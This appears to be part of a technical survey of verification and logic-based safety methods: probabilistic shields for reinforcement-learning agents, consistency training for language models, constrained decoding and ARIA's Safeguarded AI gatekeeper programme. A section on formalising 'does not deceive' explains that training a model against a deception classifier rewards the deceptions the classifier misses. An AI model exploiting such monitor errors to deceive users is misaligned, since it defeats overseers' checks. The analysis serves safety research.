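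Detecting wrong concepts requires comparing them with the true ones. If a network reads the two bits of an xor separately with the same weights, one labelled digit is enough to detect whether it has swapped 0 and 1. Tests without labels are weaker. Bortolotti and colleagues measure "concept collapse", the share of concept values that a network never uses, but a network that swaps 0 and 1 still uses both and so has zero collapse. In their puzzle about shapes and colours, Logic Tensor Networks showed almost no collapse but scored only 35 for concepts.

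An engineer can test the specification by running the verifier on a deliberately wrong network, such as one with constant outputs or swapped concepts. If the verifier proves the formula for that network, the formula needs another condition. Adding the ACAS Xu property that requires "clear of conflict" for distant intruders excludes every network that always gives the same advice, but it still permits the turn towards the intruder. To exclude that turn, someone has to think of it or see it in a simulation, then write a third property.

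## How far does the approach reach beyond small classifiers?

Most networks in the experiments so far label one small image at a time. Researchers have also applied logical losses and probabilities to agents that act over many steps and to language models. The language models discussed below have up to 70 billion weights, while the largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million, so the evidence about the language models comes from tests rather than proofs.

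### Shields for agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ and draws an action $a$ from its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, a probability distribution that is usually the output of a neural network. Training makes actions that lead to high rewards more probable.

One way to add a specification is to reward the agent for satisfying it. Varnai and Dimarogonas did this with temporal-logic robustness for their simulated robot, and others have built more complex rewards from temporal logic. An agent that learns from such rewards usually has to break a rule before it learns not to. A shield instead intervenes before the agent acts. The usual kind rejects every action it classifies as unsafe, which requires a yes-or-no answer even when the sensors are uncertain. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), Yang,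 Marra and colleagues reweight actions instead of rejecting them.

Their shield is a ProbLog program that contains the policy, the sensor readings with their probabilities, and rules about what is dangerous. In a simplified version of their example, a car's sensor gives an obstacle ahead a probability of 0.8, and a rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is then safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. Suppose that braking is always safe. The shielded policy $\pi^+$ is the probability of each action given that the step is safe, which Bayes' theorem turns into

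$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = P(a \mid s, \text{safe}) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a')\, \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

If the original policy chooses each action half the time, the calculation is:

| Action | Original policy | Probability safe | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Brake | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

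The products add up to 0.64, the probability that the original policy takes a safe step. For the shielded policy this probability is $0.22 \times 0.28 + 0.78 \times 1 = 0.84$.

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original. Let $X$ be the safety of an action drawn from the original policy. That policy is safe with probability $\mathbb{E}[X]$ and the shielded one with probability

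$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{\mathbb{E}[X]} = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\mathbb{E}[X]},$$

and a variance is never negative. The formula also shows when the shield is useless. If every action is equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the policy stays the same. And the shield excludes an action completely only if its probability of being safe is 0, so the car in the example still accelerates 22% of the time.

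The safety model computes both sides of this comparison, so the theorem holds even if the model is wrong. Suppose there is an obstacle, but the sensor gives it a probability of only 0.01. The program then gives accelerating a safety probability of 0.991, the shielded policy still accelerates about half the time, and the car crashes with a probability of about 0.45. The theorem applies to real crashes only if the sensors' probabilities match how often obstacles are present and the rules cover every relevant danger. ProbLog also treats the sensor readings as independent.

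The sensors in the experiments were small networks that were more than 99% accurate on 100 validation images. In an episode with four sensors and 200 steps, a 1% error rate would still mean about eight wrong readings.

### Results and the one-step limit

Yang and colleagues trained policies with two hidden layers of 64 units on three simple games, in which agents collected stars among fires, collected stars while ghosts chased them, or drove around a race track. Training updates the shielded policy directly and adds the semantic loss $-\ln P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$. Each game had two versions. With noisy sensors, the number of violations during training, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, averaged 0.78 over the six versions without a shield, 0.55 with a rejecting shield and 0.33 with the probabilistic shield. Rewards were slightly higher with the probabilistic shield than without a shield.

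The results behind these averages vary widely. In the easier game with stationary fires, violations fell from 0.90 to 0.01, but with a single moving ghost they fell only from 0.92 to 0.65, which is still about 4,500 violations in 600,000 steps. On the race track, the rejecting shield caused more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detect grass next to the car but not the car's inertia, so the shield approved actions that were already too late.

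A shield can look further ahead if the program also describes what may happen next. For the game with ghosts, Yang and colleagues measured the cost:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | – |

Each extra step makes the agent safer, but four steps are already impractical. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid the large circuit by learning the long-term risk. Their agent chooses between options, which are ready-made manoeuvres such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". If $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option ends at the next state $s'$, the probability that the whole option is safe satisfies

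$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[ P(\text{safe} \mid s, a) \, \big( \beta(s') + (1 - \beta(s'))\, V(s') \big) \big].$$

For example, if the first two steps of an option are certainly safe and the third is safe with probability 0.2, then $V = 0.2$ at the start. A one-step shield would not detect the danger until the third step. A small network learns $V$ from observed moves, using the one-step probabilities that the logic program already provides. The shield then reweights options by $V$ in the same way it reweighted single actions.

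Ascari and colleagues tested this on grid maps with pedestrians. On a 23-by-23 map where the agent involuntarily repeated its last move 30% of the time, violations were 75% lower than with a one-step shield if the agent learned $V$ during training, and 98% lower if it learned $V$ beforehand. On a 43-by-43 map, the agents that chose single actions never learned to reach the goal. The ready-made manoeuvres explain part of that difference, but not all of the gain in safety, since an unshielded agent with the same manoeuvres committed several times as many violations. Looking further ahead means relying on $V$, which is an estimate without an error bound. The experiments also assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, which removed the uncertainty that motivated probabilistic shields.

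### Language models that contradict themselves

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its answers can contradict each other. For example, Llama-2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, answered "yes" both to the statement that an albatross is an organism and to the statement that it is not. Such contradictions are easy to write as formulas, because the model's probability of answering "yes" to a statement can serve as the probability that the statement is true.

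Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, train language models on the semantic loss of logical formulas. Suppose a model gives "an albatross is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "an albatross can fly" 0.3. The rule "if it is a bird, it can fly" has a probability of $1 - 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.37$. This is the same expression as the Reichenbach implication, so training could also satisfy the rule by lowering the probability that an albatross is a bird. Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by adding the known truth value of the premise to the formula. The formula then holds only if both statements are true, which has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, so training raises the probability of both.

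The facts and rules came from *BeliefBank* (2021), a system that stores a model's answers outside the model and uses a constraint solver to flip those that clash. Calanzone and colleagues first trained Macaw-Large, which has 770 million weights, on facts about seven entities and tested it on facts about 85. The F1 score for facts rose from 0.81 to 0.96, and the share of implications that the model's answers satisfied rose from 0.83 to 0.99. A later solver-based method reached 0.91 on both measures without changing the model's weights, but it took about 50% longer to run.

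Ordinary training on the same labelled facts reached an F1 score of only 0.03, because about 90% of the facts are false and the model learned to label almost everything false. But this comparison favours the logical loss, because the rules contain information about facts that have no labels. When ordinary training also received a random 10% of all the facts, including some conclusions of the rules, it scored 0.91 on facts and 0.90 on implications, compared with 0.89 and 0.93 for the logical loss. With 75% of the facts, the two methods were nearly equal. An informative further test would be to apply the rules first, add the derived facts to the training data and then train in the ordinary way.

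Calanzone and colleagues also trained Llama-2 7B, with 7 billion weights. The last column averages these three measures and three others:

| Model | Facts (F1) | Implications | Negations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 7B, prompted to reason step by step | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 70B, untrained | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 7B, trained on implications | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
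| 7B, trained on implications and negations | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The model trained only on implications gave the same answer to nearly every statement and its negation, as if the word "not" made no difference. Adding the negation rule fixed this but lowered the F1 score for facts from 0.98 to 0.75. The newer Llama-3.1 8B started higher and gained less, going from an average of 0.52 without the logical loss to 0.78 with it. The 7B model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 52 to 62, although Calanzone and colleagues conclude that fluency did not suffer.

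### Transfer to facts outside the training data

In a second test, the 7B model learned properties of six broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat", and then answered questions about 432 narrower ones. The F1 score for facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and consistency on implications rose from 0.41 to 0.80, but consistency on reversed implications ("if it is not an animal, it is not a dog") fell from 0.84 to 0.59. Models trained on the *BeliefBank* rules also became more consistent on unseen multi-step science arguments. The version trained only on negations did not improve, since those arguments contain only implications.

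The training transfers mostly to related facts and to rules of the same form. Calanzone and colleagues attribute the *BeliefBank* result to the similarity between the training and test facts. They recommend training on the rules that matter for the intended use, which requires knowing those rules in advance.

High scores can also be misleading, because answering by coin toss satisfies "if A then B" 75% of the time. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a model's improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. On this scale, a probability of 0.80 for an implication becomes $(0.80 - 0.75)/(1 - 0.75) = 0.2$. The paper also shows that the raw probability of a token is a poor truth value. A small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 as the next word after "A computer is not an",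 although the completion is true, because dozens of other words would fit as well. Correcting for the number of plausible alternatives raised the value to 0.58. Current models did poorly on the paper's tests of negation and consistency, and larger models satisfied some constraints less often than smaller ones, so scale alone may not remove the problem.

Language models can also write the formulas. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) covers 18 prediction tasks with constraints of this kind. Even when the generated formula was equivalent to the correct one, the semantic loss improved the average F1 score by at most 0.02, although the gain on sudoku was 0.11 to 0.15. One faulty formula allowed only 2% of the assignments it should have. Checking formulas against the training labels would expose one that is too strict, like this one, but not one that allows too much.

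### Constraints on the text itself

A program can also enforce a rule while a language model generates text, a technique known as constrained decoding. Before the model chooses each token, the program excludes every token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy. If the model finishes the text without running out of allowed tokens, the text is guaranteed to satisfy the rule, whatever the model's weights are.

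Removing tokens can distort the model's choices, however. Suppose an answer has two words and must end in "safe". The model starts with "very" with probability 0.9 and then adds "safe" with probability 0.1. Otherwise it starts with "quite" and adds "safe" with probability 0.9. Both valid answers have probability 0.09, so each should appear half the time. But simple removal keeps both first words, since neither violates the rule, and therefore produces "very safe" 90% of the time. The correct method multiplies each token's probability by the probability that the finished text will satisfy the rule if that token is chosen. This is the same formula as for the shield, with tokens as actions. For a large language model, computing the second probability would require a sum over all possible continuations, so in practice a program has to approximate it.

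The guarantee covers only properties that a program can check from the text alone, such as valid syntax or the absence of a forbidden word, so it cannot ensure that the text contains no false statements.

### "Does not deceive" as a formula

A formula needs atomic statements that a computer can evaluate, such as "the logit of c is at least that of a" or "the car is within 3 metres of the centre". Nobody knows how to write such statements for "the model does not deceive the user". A speaker deceives by trying to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false, so the formula would need predicates for what the model believes, what it is trying to achieve and what the user will conclude. The words alone don't determine any of these. For example, "the bridge is open" is a lie if the model has information that the bridge is closed, a mistake if its information is wrong, and harmless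 in a story.

Consistency rules don't ensure that a model's answers are true. Calanzone and colleagues define a belief as the answer the model gives, so false answers that are consistent with each other satisfy their formulas as well as true answers do.

One option is to train a classifier $D$ that scores how deceptive an answer looks, and to use "$D(\text{prompt}, \text{answer}) \le 0.1$" as the atomic statement. Every method for turning formulas into losses then applies, but any guarantee covers only $D$'s score. Suppose $D$ detects 99% of the deceptive answers in a test set. If 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are deceptive, $D$ misses about one. Training the model to lower $D$'s score favours any answer that scores low, including the kind of deception that $D$ misses, so the 99% no longer describes the answers the model gives afterwards. Keeping $D$ fixed during training prevents the definition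 of deception from changing, but training can still exploit $D$'s errors.

Verification becomes harder too, because the verifier has to analyse the language model and the classifier together. There is also no obvious region of inputs to verify, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt, whereas a small box around an image contains images that look alike. Checking every prompt individually is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens.

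### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

A different way to specify safety is to define harm in a model of the world instead of in the network's outputs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a £59 million programme on this idea. Its original thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argues that tests of AI models give little assurance, because evaluators can try only finitely many questions. It asks instead for a bound that holds for every starting condition $C$ in an infinite family $I$:

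$$P(\text{unsafe outcome} \mid C) \le p \quad \text{for every } C \text{ in } I.$$

An unsafe outcome might be an injury that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Frontier AI models would help experts write the model of the world and the specification, search for a proof, and train a network that is easy to verify. The arrangement, which Dalrymple calls a gatekeeper, would let the network act only within the proved limits. The suggested training methods included probabilistic shielding.

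Such a bound combines "for every" with a probability, and the programme's theory projects are responsible for the languages for stating it. One project listed under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML", led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey. Predicate logic is logic with quantifiers. Judging by its title, the project addresses the gap in Quantitative Linear Logic, whose exact link between loss and satisfaction covers only formulas without quantifiers.

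The programme's aims have since changed. In version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that AI had progressed faster than expected and that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. The new goal is for AI agents to produce software, hardware designs and other artefacts together with proofs that they are correct. The first focus is cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is now spending £22 million on eight projects. The theory projects' contracts did not change.

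The new goal avoids much of the difficulty of verifying networks. If an AI model writes a sorting program and a proof that the program's output is always in order and contains the same items as the input, a small proof checker can confirm the result. The size of the AI model doesn't matter, because the proof is about the program. But each output of the model needs its own proof, and some outputs, such as advice to a user, can't have one because they have no formal meaning. When the product is a network that steers a machine or balances a power grid, someone still has to verify the network. Ammann keeps neural controllers within the programme's scope and proposes learned certificates for them. Quantitative logics therefore remain relevant to ARIA's plans, but more for controllers and certificates than for general-purpose AI models.

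### The case against guarantees

Dalrymple lists three objections from sceptics: nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, training a system that provably meets a specification would not be economically competitive, and nobody would use such systems when ordinary AI is available. Dalrymple planned to answer each with a demonstration. Experts would write specifications with new tools, a learned controller would beat uncertified ones in simulation while staying within proved bounds, and an organisation would use such a system.

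ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning area and the next funding call for cyber-physical applications. It cited the pace of AI progress, not a failed attempt, so the second and third replies remain largely untested. Ammann's best evidence comes from an earlier US military programme, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Those components were conventional software, such as the seL4 microkernel, whose designers could specify exactly what each function should do.

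The first objection applies to both versions of the programme. A proof about a power grid covers only the equations used to model it, and those equations may leave out whatever causes the next failure. Ammann accepts that trust rests on the specifications and assumptions, and wants better tools for people to audit them. Both versions also include plans to compare incoming observations with the model of the world while the system runs, and to pair the main controller with a more cautious backup. These are good safeguards against slow or visible departures from the model, but they do not help if the sensors miss the change or if the backup controller's own proof relies on the same mistaken equation.
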